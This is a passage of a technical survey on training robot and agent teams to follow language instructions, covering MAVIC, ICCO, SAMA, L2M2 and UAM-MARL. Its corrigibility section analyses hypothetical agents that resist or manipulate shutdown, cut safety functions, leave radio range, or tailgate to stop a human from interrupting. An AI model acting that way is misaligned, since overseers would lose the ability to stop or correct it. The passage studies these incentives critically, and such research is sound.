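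r_c + γ^τ · V(h′, c)

For the chef, the correction is 0.9 × (10 + 5) = 13.5, which raises the target from −3.5 to 10. The target is now the same whether or not somebody bans the board. The program makes the same kind of correction when an instruction ends and the agent returns to its ordinary task.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with this correction, a policy's value under an instruction equals its value in a separate problem where that instruction never changes. A policy that is optimal in the combined problem is therefore also optimal for each instruction on its own, so one network can, in principle, learn every instruction without performing worse on the ordinary task.

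The theorem applies to exact values, but the program has to use estimates from a critic that is still learning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be poor when agents see little of the situation or when an instruction is rare. They also argue that training converges to the optimal policy, but this depends on the corrections matching the true values. Their implementation assumes that no second instruction interrupts the first, so a user cannot cancel an instruction while the agents are following it.

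The theorem doesn't guarantee obedience either. An optimal policy earns as much as possible under R_c, so it obeys only if R_c makes obeying the best choice. If the reward under "go to the small boxes" still included 300 points for the large box, a penalty of 50 might not be enough to make obeying the best choice, even if the correction were exact.

### What the correction achieved

Lin and colleagues tested MAVIC in the kitchen, in box pushing and in a warehouse where two mobile robots and a robot arm bring tools to human workers. They compared it with the naive method and with "switch" training, in which the instruction, if there is one, stays the same throughout each episode. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs. As before, the base score comes from episodes without instructions.

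| Method | Overcooked, base score | Overcooked, compliance (%) | Box pushing, base score | Box pushing, compliance (%) | Warehouse, base score | Warehouse, compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122.3 ± 0.6 | 99 ± 1.3 | 288.3 ± 4.1 | 99 or 50 | 438.9 ± 15.2 | 93 ± 2.0 |
| Naive | 3.6 ± 10.0 | 93 ± 3.3 | 270.6 ± 5.7 | 5 ± 5.0 | 359.1 ± 63.6 | 92 ± 1.3 |
| Switch | 104.0 ± 49.5 | 99 ± 0.1 | 267.9 ± 3.9 | 6 ± 7.9 | 454.5 ± 30.1 | 86 ± 21 |
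| Trained without instructions | 152.3 ± 22.0 | n/a | 290.4 ± 0.01 | n/a | 473.7 ± 13.4 | n/a |

Lin and colleagues report conflicting compliance rates for MAVIC in box pushing. The rate is 99 percent in their text but 50 percent in their results table, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Both figures are far above the naive method's 5 percent, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a person directing the robots.

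In the warehouse, MAVIC complied 93 percent of the time and the naive method 92 percent. The instructions have the form "fetch tool 2 first", and the team has to deliver every tool anyway, so obeying changes only the order of the work. MAVIC had a higher base score than the naive method, whose base score also varied widely between runs. Switch training had a higher base score than MAVIC but complied less reliably.

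In the kitchen, MAVIC's correction raised the base score from 3.6 to 122, but agents that had never received an instruction scored 152. Under the theorem, an optimal policy would have no such loss, so the loss must come from how the agents learn. Perhaps the critic's estimates were inaccurate, or the agents had too little practice at the ordinary task. Their networks are also small, with layers 32 units wide, and have to learn the task and all the instructions together.

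Switch training avoids the coupling because an instruction never changes during an episode. However, an agent that has learned to obey "don't move" stays where it started for the whole episode, so it never learns what to do if it receives that instruction elsewhere. In some kitchen runs, the agents also learned to follow restrictions that nobody had given, which explains much of the variation in their base score.

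Another experiment tested whether separate networks would be enough. Each agent had one actor and critic for the ordinary task and another pair for instructions, and each pair learned only from its own kind of experience. This version still did worse than MAVIC while instructions were active. At each switch between the task and an instruction, the estimate of future reward still came from the other side of the switch, so the values were still mixed despite the separate networks and data.

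Lin and colleagues compared MAVIC with the naive method at three stages of training in the kitchen. The naive agents followed instructions slightly more often at every stage because they behaved as if an instruction were already active.

The kitchen's compliance figures also come from easy instructions. Almost all the instructions in the published list are to avoid something or stay in place, so an agent that stood still would comply with nearly all of them. A harder test would include more requests that require the agent to do something, like "get me the lettuce".

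### New wordings and impossible requests

Lin and colleagues gave the trained kitchen agents three sentences that were not in the training set. The agents complied 99.9 percent of the time with "the delivery is mine" and "i've got the right cutting board", and 99.0 percent of the time with "i will get plate 1". This is a modest test of language because two of the sentences resemble training phrases. "i will get plate 1" differs from "i'll get plate 1" only by a contraction, and "i've got the right cutting board" is close to "i'll handle the right cutting board".

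The agents did not respond sensibly to impossible requests. They chose the same macro-action with high probability whether the instruction was "fly" or "spin around the room". Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small range of sentences used in training. A frozen encoder produces a vector for any sentence, but the training described here does not teach the agents to recognise when a vector matches no instruction they know.

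An agent that doesn't understand an order would often do better to continue its work. RED's agents failed to do this too. When Xu and colleagues replaced every word of the good commands with a marker for unknown words, RED won 24.7 percent of its games, compared with 57.8 percent when it received no command. Putting the same marker in front of an intact command did almost no harm.

### Indifference to a change of goal

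MAVIC's correction closely resembles an older proposal in AI safety. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI system with explosives attached and a person ready to detonate them if it misbehaves. A capable system would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing that reason by making the system indifferent to whether the explosives detonate.

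Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will pay to prevent people from pressing the button. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. To balance the two, they add a correction to U_S for each first action a that the agent might take:

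f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot at a concert gives "18 and over" wristbands to guests and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everyone a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. As in the kitchen, the reward for the later job distorts how the robot does the earlier one. The paper's correction, applied when the robot changes jobs, adds the best value the robot could still have expected under the old reward and subtracts the value it expects under the new one.

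| Method | Value added | Value subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | normal work, if nobody presses the button | shutdown, if somebody does |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | the best possible future under the old reward | the agent's expected future under the new reward |
| MAVIC | the policy's future under the old instruction | the policy's future under the new instruction |

The guarantees are also similar. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that their agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new reward afterwards. Soares and colleagues prove that, until their agent observes whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts as if it believed nobody would press it. MAVIC's ideal agent similarly plans as if its current instruction will last forever.

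MAVIC avoids one problem with Soares and colleagues' formula, which compensates the agent with the average value of the cases in which nobody presses the button. The agent can influence which cases those are. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, only heads remains among the cases without a press, and its expected value rises from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. MAVIC compares two instructions after the same history. If the agent has already seen tails, the correction adds only the value of tails, so the agent gains nothing by arranging an interruption.

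The problem could return if people know something the agents don't. Suppose a supervisor says "stop" only when they see a danger the robot can't. The critic learns the value of continuing from episodes where the supervisor stayed silent, which are the safe ones. The correction would then compensate the robot as if there had been no danger. Lin and colleagues' instructions arrive at random, so their experiments don't test this case.

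The effect of the compensation generally depends on its details. *Corrigibility* assumes that the agent can calculate expected values exactly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the point where someone can shut it down. This version doesn't always remove the agent's incentive to avoid that point.

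### No reason to prepare or to keep listening

Indifference has a drawback even when the correction is exact. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent won't give up even a little to remain able to shut down. For example, if it writes the control software for heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. It would remove the shutdown function if that made its normal work slightly easier.

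The same reasoning applies to an ideal MAVIC agent. In the resource game, people might often say "gather at the centre", and robots that stayed a little closer to the centre could respond faster. But the value the robots place on collecting resources doesn't include the benefit of being well placed to obey, so they wouldn't give up any collecting to stay closer. If they could collect slightly faster by driving out of radio range, they would. None of Lin and colleagues' tasks allows an agent to affect whether an instruction reaches it, so this weakness can't show up in their compliance figures.

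A naively trained agent anticipates instructions, which can lead it to prepare for them but can also ruin its ordinary work. The correction removes both effects. Soares and colleagues identify the same conflict in their own proposal, where an agent can't act exactly as if nobody will ever press the button and also spend effort on keeping the button working.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest giving the agent a small stake in the change by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. In MAVIC, this would restore a little of the coupling, but it would help only if the future under an instruction had positive value for the agent. The chef's future under the instruction is worth −5, so a small stake in it would give the chef a slight reason to avoid being instructed.

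Armstrong and O'Rourke treat indifference as a step towards corrigibility, in which an agent actively helps people correct it. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to tolerate changes, avoid manipulating people, repair or report broken safety measures, and ensure any agents it creates are corrigible too. Anyone who wants a team to stay within earshot would have to reward that behaviour separately or enforce it outside the learning process.

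### When someone interrupts a teammate

In a team, agents can also learn from instructions that others receive. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car learns to prevent these interruptions by following too closely, despite a small penalty. Adam can still take control but no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

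For a single agent, safe interruptibility means that interruptions during training don't change what the agent eventually learns to do. Applying a safe single-agent method to each car separately wouldn't prevent the problem, since Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility for teams by two conditions. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and the way they update their values after a given action must not depend on how often people interrupt.

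Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent sees what all the others did, because the agent can then attribute a bad result to the combination of actions. Agents that learn only from their own actions can't do this. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof, two agents earn 1 point when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. If it explores by choosing at random a fifth of the time, choosing 0 earns the first agent a point 10 percent of the time without interruptions. If people interrupt nine times out of ten, this falls to 1 percent. The first agent can't tell that interruptions are the reason, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

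El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending all the agents a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, and leaving the interrupted steps out of the training data. A team that has to follow instructions can't discard those steps, because it learns to obey from them. Lin and colleagues' formal model offers another solution by including the current instruction in every agent's observation. In their experiments, though, instructions and penalties apply to individual agents, and in the warehouse only the robot arm earns or loses reward for complying. If a chef doesn't know that someone has told its partner to stop chopping, MAVIC's correction for the partner won't help, and the chef will just learn that its partner sometimes leaves the vegetables uncut.

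## Giving each agent its part of one team instruction

A chef can't adapt to an instruction that only its partner has heard. But even when every agent hears the instruction, agents that see different things still have to work out who does which part.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, explain with a small example why a team may need an overview. Several agents with different skill levels each decide whether to do a job, and the team earns

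R = max(cᵢ·uᵢ) + 1 − Σ uᵢ

where cᵢ is the skill of agent i, and uᵢ is 1 if it takes part and 0 if it doesn't. With skills of 5, 4 and 2, the team earns 5 if only the best agent goes, 4 if only the second best goes, and 3 if all of them go. "One of you guard the base" poses the same problem. A team whose members never change can learn by trial and error who should respond. When members come and go, an agent can't tell from its own skill whether it is the best one present, and news that travels from neighbour to neighbour may arrive too late.

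Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore add a coach, a network that has a full view of the game and divides the work by periodically sending each player a vector of numbers, called its strategy. In their rescue game, teams with a coach did best. Without a coach, players with a full view did worse than players with a narrow view.

### A coordinator for the resource game

Yano and colleagues adapt this design to instructions in words. Their method, ICCO (short for Instruction-Conditioned Coordinator), works in three steps:

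1. GPT-4o receives the typed instruction and the robots' starting positions. It first describes how the robots should move, then writes a list of waypoints, or points along a route, for each robot.
2. The coordinator, a trained network that sees the whole field, combines all the waypoints v with the current state s. It computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution, {μ, Σ} = g(s, v), and draws a message zⁱ for each robot from it.
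3. Each robot takes the action with the highest value given its own history and its message, argmax Qⁱ(τⁱ, a | zⁱ).

Messages travel only from the coordinator to the robots. The robots don't receive the sentence, so they can't interpret it in conflicting ways.

GPT-4o isn't used in training. Instead, a program picks random waypoints around each robot's current position every four steps, and the coordinator and the robots learn together from these. Calling a language model inside the training loop would be slow and expensive, and practising many phrasings would take longer still. Like the football players who learn from style numbers alone, the robots can then follow wording that nobody anticipated, as long as GPT-4o can turn it into a route. The system can't use an instruction like "guard more", which doesn't describe a route. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only instructions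 about movement on a flat field, and that a wider range of tasks needs a better way of turning language into numbers.

### The price of leaving the route

The reward adds a term for the instruction to the points for collecting and defending:

r = r_task + r_inst, where r_inst = 1.3 · (e_cos + 0.1 · e_dist)

Here e_cos is the cosine of the angle between the robot's latest move and the direction of the route at the nearest waypoint. It is 1 for a move along the route, 0 for a move at right angles to it, and −1 for a move backwards. The distance to the nearest waypoint is e_dist. As printed, the formula would slightly reward a robot for straying, so probably either the plus sign is a mistake or e_dist is meant to be negative.

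Under the directional part of the reward, a robot earns 1.3 points less for a step sideways than for a step along its route, and 2.6 less for a step backwards. A resource is worth 6 points in all, which justifies about four steps sideways or two backwards. Stopping an invader that would otherwise reach home changes the reward by 8, which justifies about six steps sideways or three backwards. These estimates ignore discounting and the distance term. The team is flexible because these rewards can outweigh the points lost by leaving the route. Doubling the directional weight to 2.6 would roughly halve the number of steps that each reward justifies.

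The speaker can't adjust this balance between the order and the task. GPT-4o is prompted to comply strictly with the order and isn't given the task, so any compromise comes from the trained networks. Waypoints also don't encode urgency. "Drift to the right when you have time" and "go right now and forget the invader" could produce the same route, which the robots would then weigh against the task in the same way. A person who needed the robots out of the way at once would see it as disobedience if they completed the interception.

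### Making the messages matter

A robot trained on the reward alone could ignore its message. Training therefore also maximises the mutual information between the messages and the robots' later behaviour, which measures how much someone could learn about a message by watching what its receiver does next. Liu, Liu and colleagues had introduced a similar term for their coach, reasoning that an observer should be able to identify a player's strategy from its later behaviour.

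Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly here, so Yano and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it:

I ≥ E[log q(z | ζ, s, v)] + H(z | s, v)

In this formula, ζ stands for the robots' observations and actions over the next T steps, and q is an extra network that predicts the messages from ζ. The first term rises as the predictions improve. The entropy H is high when the coordinator varies its messages in a given situation.

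Suppose the coordinator has only two messages and sends each half the time, so that H is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the robot's moves always reveal which message it received, the first term is 0 and the bound is 0.69. If the robot ignores its messages, q can only guess, so the first term is −0.69 and the bound falls to 0. The bound is also 0 if the coordinator always sends the same message, because q always guesses correctly but H is 0. The term therefore favours varied messages that visibly change the robot's behaviour. It doesn't specify which message should go with which behaviour, so the waypoints and the reward still have to link "right" to moving right.

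### How the robots handled the two demands

Yano and colleagues compared ICCO with robots trained by ordinary QMIX, which received waypoints but had no coordinator. The QMIX robots saw only their surroundings in one version and the whole field in the other. In each of the first test's 20 trials, a program generated waypoints that led the three robots through the four quarters of the field in turn, with 145 steps for each quarter. In the quarter the paper shows in detail, both QMIX teams stayed in the right area but failed to bring resources home or stop the invader. ICCO's robots stayed roughly in the area and did both jobs. ICCO without the mutual-information term did neither job well, even though its coordinator saw the whole field.

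The second test used four written instructions: "Go Right", "Move Top", "Gather Center" and "Spread Out". "Gather Center" fits the task, and with that instruction ICCO's robots came closer to the centre, collected more and stopped more invaders than QMIX robots with a full view. The other three instructions conflict with the task. The QMIX robots followed them but largely neglected the task, while ICCO's robots kept defending but collected less effectively. According to the project page by Yano and colleagues, when robots were told to go right, those in the upper area prioritised defence, those in the lower area prioritised collecting, and those already on the right prioritised the instruction.

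ICCO earned the highest total reward in both tests, but this total combines instruction following and task success using weights the designer chose. A team could raise its total by stopping more invaders while following the instruction less closely, which may have happened in three of the four cases. Yano and colleagues don't report a separate compliance rate or a score for the team working without instructions.

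They also ran the trained policy on four-legged Unitree Go1 robots with grippers, with a small wheeled robot as the invader. When told to "go right", the robots behaved much as they had in simulation, although there are no counts from these runs. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robots, the resources and the invader. Outside a laboratory, the coordinator would need another source for its full view.

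### Could a prompt replace the coordinator?

In the last experiment, Yano and colleagues removed the coordinator and gave GPT-4o a longer prompt that described the resources, the invader and the rewards. GPT-4o's waypoints then went directly to robots trained with QMIX. The table gives the average counts over 20 trials.

| Method | Picked up | Delivered | Invaders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware prompt, robots trained only to follow waypoints | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |
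| Task-aware prompt, robots also trained on the task | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
| ICCO | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came from training the robots on the task. Without that training, they stopped only two invaders, even with a prompt that explained the rewards. If the ± figures are standard deviations, ICCO's lead in defence over the better of the prompted teams is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even though the ranges overlap. Its leads in pick-ups and deliveries are only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

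Yano and colleagues tested one model from 2024 with one engineered prompt, which is too little to support their conclusion that a language model with prompt engineering can't replace the coordinator. The prompt listed only the starting positions, and in the experiment with written instructions, they queried GPT-4o only once per 145-step instruction. If they did the same here, GPT-4o had to plan an interception without information about where the invader would go, while the coordinator could follow the game as it developed. The prompt included an instruction to respond to invaders in real time, but GPT-4o can't do that with a route written in advance. The comparison would be fairer if they queried the model again whenever an invader appeared.

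*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) tests more frequent prompting in a related task. Teams of four to ten simulated robots search for resources and bring them to a central zone. Each robot prompts GPT-5-mini for its next action whenever it makes a delivery, returns empty-handed, or searches for a minute without finding anything. The model selects from a short list of actions, such as returning to the last place where the robot found something, and an ordinary controller carries out the choice. These teams collected more than a conventional method in 33 of 36 settings, with an average improvement of 70 percent. The improvement was 142 percent when resources lay in clusters and 19 percent when they were scattered at random.

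The conventional method had been tuned for only one of the 36 settings, because tuning it for each would have taken about 21,600 hours. The robots also had no invader to stop and no human instruction to follow. Each call took 6.6 seconds on average, which is acceptable after a delivery but probably too slow for an interception. A prompted model may therefore be able to decide which robot should guard, but it would still need a trained policy to catch the invader.

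### Storing the plan in each robot

The system by Sebastián and colleagues needs neither a coordinator nor a language model that generates text during operation. It treats a task as a finite automaton, a list of subtasks with rules for moving between them:

h′ = δ(h, p)

where h is the current subtask, p is an event, and h′ is the next subtask. For "Find the blue flag, spot the switch, and head for the target", the automaton starts with the search for the flag. It moves to the switch when a robot sees blue, then to the target when a robot reaches the switch, and it ignores everything else.

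Before deployment, a multimodal language model (one that also reads images) writes such automata as scripts for a range of tasks. A program steps through the scripts at random and records which events lead to which subtasks. A recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state x from one step to the next, then learns to reproduce these records:

x = f(x_previous, p | E)

E, the sentence vector of the team's instruction, is an input at every step, so the same event can have different effects under different instructions. For example, "spotted enemy" makes the robots change from a wide formation to a tight one if the team has to find a flag and defend it, but has no effect if the team only has to find the flag and reach the goal.

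Each robot runs its own copy of this network. A second network, a graph neural network, chooses the robot's movements from x and from what the robot and its neighbours observe. The language model provides only the order of the subtasks. The second network learns how to do them by reinforcement learning, one subtask at a time, so somebody must still supply a reward for each.

The recurrent network predicted the right subtask every time, including on sequences kept out of training. But the researchers split 500 sequences per task into training and test sets, so both sets covered the same tasks. The test therefore shows that the network learned the logic of these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the network can work out a new one.

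Sebastián and colleagues tested the complete system with three robots in an arena with four rooms, where hitting a switch in each of the first three rooms opens the way to the next. Over 500 runs, they compared the system with robots rewarded only for approaching their goals and with robots trained on a hand-written reward for each stage.

- Starting in the last room, where only the final stretch remained, all three methods succeeded every time.
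- With the simple reward, robots that started further back learned to hit the first switch but not to open the later rooms.
- The hand-written reward worked much better, but failed when the robots started in different rooms and needed to do different things.
- The language-based system reached every room by the end of training, and was the only one that reliably finished when each robot started in a different room.

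In the comparison, each language-based robot could receive a sentence about its own starting subtask, such as "Head to the second trigger in the second room from the left", while the others received no language. This gave the language-based robots extra help, but it also brings back some of the work of instructing robots one by one. When the sentence was too vague, the network sometimes started in the wrong subtask.

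In another task, the team had to find a flag and take it to a switch before going to its goals. In simulation, a policy trained with three robots also finished this task with 6, 9 and 12, although performance dropped gradually as the team grew. Each decision took less than a millisecond per robot. Three real RoboMaster ground robots performed the task without further training, and recovered when a person picked some of them up and moved them. About six seconds into one run, the researchers announced that the flag was lost. The robots turned back, found it again after about three seconds and continued to the switch.

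Each robot follows the plan independently but still depends on its neighbours' reports, which it can combine with its own using a simple rule such as OR or AND. With OR, one mistaken sighting of the flag could send the whole neighbourhood to the next subtask, while with AND, one robot that missed the flag could keep all the others from moving on. Sebastián and colleagues suggest that a system could derive the rule from the instruction itself, but leave this to future work.

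In these experiments, the instruction is the entire task. The robots never have to choose between following it and continuing with other work, so the experiments don't test obedience the way ICCO's do.

### What has to travel between robots

In *Language-Guided Pattern Formation for Swarm Robotics with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Kuroki and colleagues (2024) have the language model alone divide the work. A user asks for a pattern, such as a circle, a tree or a house. The model takes the number of robots into account and writes one coordinate for each, and a trained policy moves the robots to their places without collisions. The language model therefore chooses each robot's destination, which a person did in the work of Morad and colleagues.

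Yano and colleagues say this method depends on extensive communication between robots, but Liu, Kuroki and colleagues say the robots coordinate without direct communication, each acting on its own observations. A robot with a coordinate needs neither the meaning of "house" nor the other robots' destinations. The method works for patterns because no decisions remain once each robot has a place. If an invader appeared, the coordinates would stay the same until somebody asked for new ones.

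Other systems do rely on conversation. *LLM2Swarm* (2024) proposes two designs, one in which each robot runs its own language model and the robots reason and plan together in ordinary language. The demonstrations are proofs of concept. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such conversations work with recent models. Three simulated robots receive one instruction, such as serving a sandwich, and must decide whether it is safe to carry out. One robot may know that fruit with black dots is spoiled, while only another can see the tomato. They exchange messages for ten rounds and then vote. Half the cases are safe, so a team that always refuses is right 50 percent of the time.

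Without discussion rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the bedroom task. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved the household tasks but struggled in a six-room hospital. Teams failed partly because robots didn't share what they knew in time, and partly because they drew the wrong conclusion from what they had shared. Requiring robots to share what they know, check claims against what they see, and then vote raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. When every robot received all the images and facts, GPT-5.6 luna got every living-room case right. In that task, at least, the difficulty was combining scattered information rather than judging it, which supports the case for a coordinator that sees everything.

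| Design | What divides the instruction | Use of a language model in operation | What a robot needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, as in ICCO | a trained coordinator | one call per instruction | messages based on a view of the whole field |
| Assigned places, by Liu, Kuroki and colleagues | the language model | one call per pattern | one coordinate |
| Distilled plan, by Sebastián and colleagues | each robot's own networks | none, apart from encoding the sentence | its neighbours' observations and events |
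| Conversation, as studied by Teymoorianfard and colleagues | the robots together | every round, on every robot | messages from all its teammates |

Broadcasting doesn't have to use much radio time. The coach in the work by Liu, Liu and colleagues can also learn when a new message is worth sending, and performance stayed high when it communicated as little as 13 percent of the time. But if the coordinator fails, none of the robots get new directions.

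Yoshida and Sueoka (2025), in *Communication-Free Adaptive Swarm Robotic System*, plan for disaster areas where radio links are unreliable. Each robot's language model answers a questionnaire-style prompt and selects one of several trained policies, and the robots exchange no messages. The robots search for an object they must carry together, so Yoshida and Sueoka measure how often a robot picks the same policy as those nearby. This measure is sensible for carrying, but for "one of you guard the base", a team would get a perfect score if every robot chose to guard and none collected resources.

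## Splitting a goal into subgoals with a language model

"One of you guard the base" only requires a team to settle who does what. A goal like "deliver onion soup" also requires an order of work, because nobody can serve a soup until somebody has carried onions to the pot. ICCO's coordinator, which works from routes, can't plan such an order. Several research groups therefore have a language model plan the work and leave the acting to trained policies, which decide much faster. Their systems run through roughly the same loop:

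1. A program describes the current state in words.
2. The language model reads this description and the goal, and proposes what the team should achieve next.
3. The model splits this aim into subgoals and assigns one to each agent.
4. Each agent's policy receives its subgoal as an input and chooses an action at every step.
5. If a subgoal fails, the model receives a report of the failure and plans again.

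Text about cooking shows that preparation comes before serving, so a language model trained on it can use that order from the start. Agents rewarded only for finished soups would have to discover the order by chance.

### An early planner for kitchens and battles

*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) presents SAMA, an early system of this kind that uses GPT-4 as the planner. Its prompt for Forced Coordination, the kitchen where a counter separates the two chefs, includes a worked example in which there are no onions in the pot or on the counter, so the team's next goal is to make onion soup. One chef should bring an onion to the counter while the other goes there and waits. A second example shows how to assign these subgoals. Only chef A can fetch an onion, because chef A is in the room with the onions.

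Before the agents train, the language model prepares what they need. It condenses research papers about the game into a short manual, invents varied game situations, and writes suitable subgoals for each. It also writes small Python functions that return 1 if a subgoal is complete and 0 if it isn't. The agents then learn a policy

π(a | o, z, g)

where o is the agent's observation, z the manual and g the subgoal, and the Python functions supply the reward. As with ICCO, training doesn't have to wait for the language model.

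If one of these functions returns 0 during play, it triggers a step called self-reflection. GPT-4 reviews the failed plan, attributes the failure to the goal, the split or the assignment, and corrects that part. The program then resets the game, replays the earlier subgoals up to the point of failure, and tries the new plan. It allows up to three such trials, and the reported scores exclude them. This works in a simulator with deterministic policies, but a physical robot can't reset its surroundings after a failure such as dropping a plate.

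In five Overcooked kitchens, SAMA used a tenth to a fifth as many training samples as the best earlier methods and came close to or beat their scores. Li, Qiao and colleagues show the final scores only in charts. They compared the methods by self-play, although several of the strongest competing methods were designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The sample count covers the agents' training but excludes the language model's computation.

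Their second test used MiniRTS, the strategy game with typed orders, which they changed so that two agents each control half the army. SAMA won nearly as often as RED, Xu and colleagues' method that alternates between training to win and training to imitate. But SAMA's policy started from RED's trained network and went through the same further training. The two differed only in testing, where GPT-4 wrote SAMA's orders and a script with information about the enemy's army wrote RED's. The result is therefore little evidence about learning, but it shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a script at choosing which units to build.

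### How much the prompts contained

The MiniRTS prompt gives GPT-4 a great deal of help with that choice. It lists which unit beats which, describes the enemy's army, and restricts subgoals to three forms: mining, constructing a named building, and training a given number of a named unit. It also includes a worked example that subtracts the team's 3 spearmen from the enemy's 7 catapults and orders 4 more spearmen. The choice is easier still because the opponent builds only two types of unit per game. Once the army is under way, the planner sends no more orders and the policy controls the fighting by itself.

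Each Overcooked kitchen has its own prompt. The prompt for Forced Coordination specifies which room holds the onions, plates, pots and serving counter, and its examples show how to divide the work between the two rooms.

Li, Qiao and colleagues tested some of these aids. Performance fell significantly when the model no longer listed the game's usable objects before setting goals. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 also caused a large drop. Three worked examples were no better than one. Every test included the manual and at least one worked example, so we don't know how well SAMA would plan in a game that SAMA's designers hadn't explained to it.

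### Translating between positions and words

Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2025), in *L2M2*, tested the two-level design on navigation, with a much smaller planner, Llama 3.1 8B. Their translator gives the model five kinds of information:

- the agents' coordinates
- obstacles in eight directions
- the moves the model may choose from
- each agent's distance to the target
- the distance it would have left after each possible move

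The model gives one move for every agent in a single reply. A program checks that the format is correct and that each move is on the list, and returns an error message if either check fails. A second translator then adds the chosen moves to the agents' observations, so the agents never process language. They learn from the ordinary reward plus a reward for their subgoals.

In an open field in the simulator VMAS, agents trained under this planner won 94.8 percent of episodes after 200,000 steps. Agents trained by QMIX alone needed a million steps, five times as many, to reach 95.6 percent. In a harder scenario, where the agents have to pass through a gap in a wall, L2M2 won 8.8 percent of episodes after 200,000 steps and QMIX won 6.3 percent after 1.5 million. Neither team had learned this harder task, so the difference in steps there is little evidence that the planner speeds up training.

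The other environment, MOSMAC, uses a StarCraft II map on which four tanks have to navigate cliffs, ramps and dead ends. In one version, people marked waypoints along three paths, while in the other the planner has to find its own way. The table gives average wins and standard deviations.

| Planner | Wins with marked waypoints (%) | Wins without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0 |
| A program that picks a marked path at random | 83.1 ± 11.0 | n/a |
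| HiSOMA, which uses a trained planner | 94.4 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 14.1 |
| L2M2 | 98.8 ± 2.8 | 68.1 ± 25.1 |

The second column is the stronger evidence that language models can plan, although results varied widely among the five sets of trained agents. Llama's routes led the tanks through the middle of the map, as an experienced player's would. However, training from scratch failed completely in the version without waypoints, so Geng and colleagues had Llama direct agents that had already learned to drive by following people's subgoals on the marked paths.

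The translator may also explain some of L2M2's success. It calculates how far from the target each move would leave an agent, so a short program could pick the unobstructed move with the smallest distance. Comparing L2M2 with such a program would have shown how much of the planning Llama did, but Geng and colleagues don't make this comparison.

### Planning when perception is unreliable

Unlike a program that reads exact coordinates from a simulator, a household robot may mistake a cup for a bowl. Song and Li (2026) address this in *UAM-MARL* by attaching a confidence to what the robots perceive. One language model splits the instruction into subtasks and graphs their dependencies, and a second looks for impossible steps. Another component compares the plan with what the robots perceive and requests a new subgoal if the match scores below 0.7. A program also removes unnecessary loops from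 the graph, since two robots waiting for each other would never start.

Confidence enters the reward as well:

R(s, a) = Σ ωₖ · pₖ · rₖ(s, a)

where rₖ is one part of the reward, such as task progress or safety, ωₖ is its weight, and pₖ is the confidence in the perception behind it. If a robot delivers what is probably a cup, at a confidence of 0.6, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.6. A misidentified bowl then does less damage to training.

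Song and Li tested teams of four agents in four simulated homes, with more than 100 runs for each. The table lists the homes in the same order throughout.

| Method | Success (%) | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| One language model directs all the agents | 59, 54, 58, 51 | 6.3, 7.8, 7.5, 8.8 |
| Each agent has a language model, and they negotiate | 67, 62, 64, 60 | 10.6, 14.2, 13.6, 16.3 |
| UAM-MARL | 95, 91, 92, 89 | 0.9, 1.8, 1.7, 2.2 |

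Tokens are the word-pieces that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine what it costs to run. Song and Li don't explain the scale of their token figures, but negotiation used 7 to 12 times as many tokens as UAM-MARL, and central direction used 4 to 7 times as many. These ratios favour UAM-MARL because they come from testing and leave out the tokens it uses in training, which runs for up to 10,000 episodes, each beginning with a new plan. UAM-MARL's high success rates reflect both its handling of uncertainty and this training, which the other two methods lack.

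### Free text against a fixed rule

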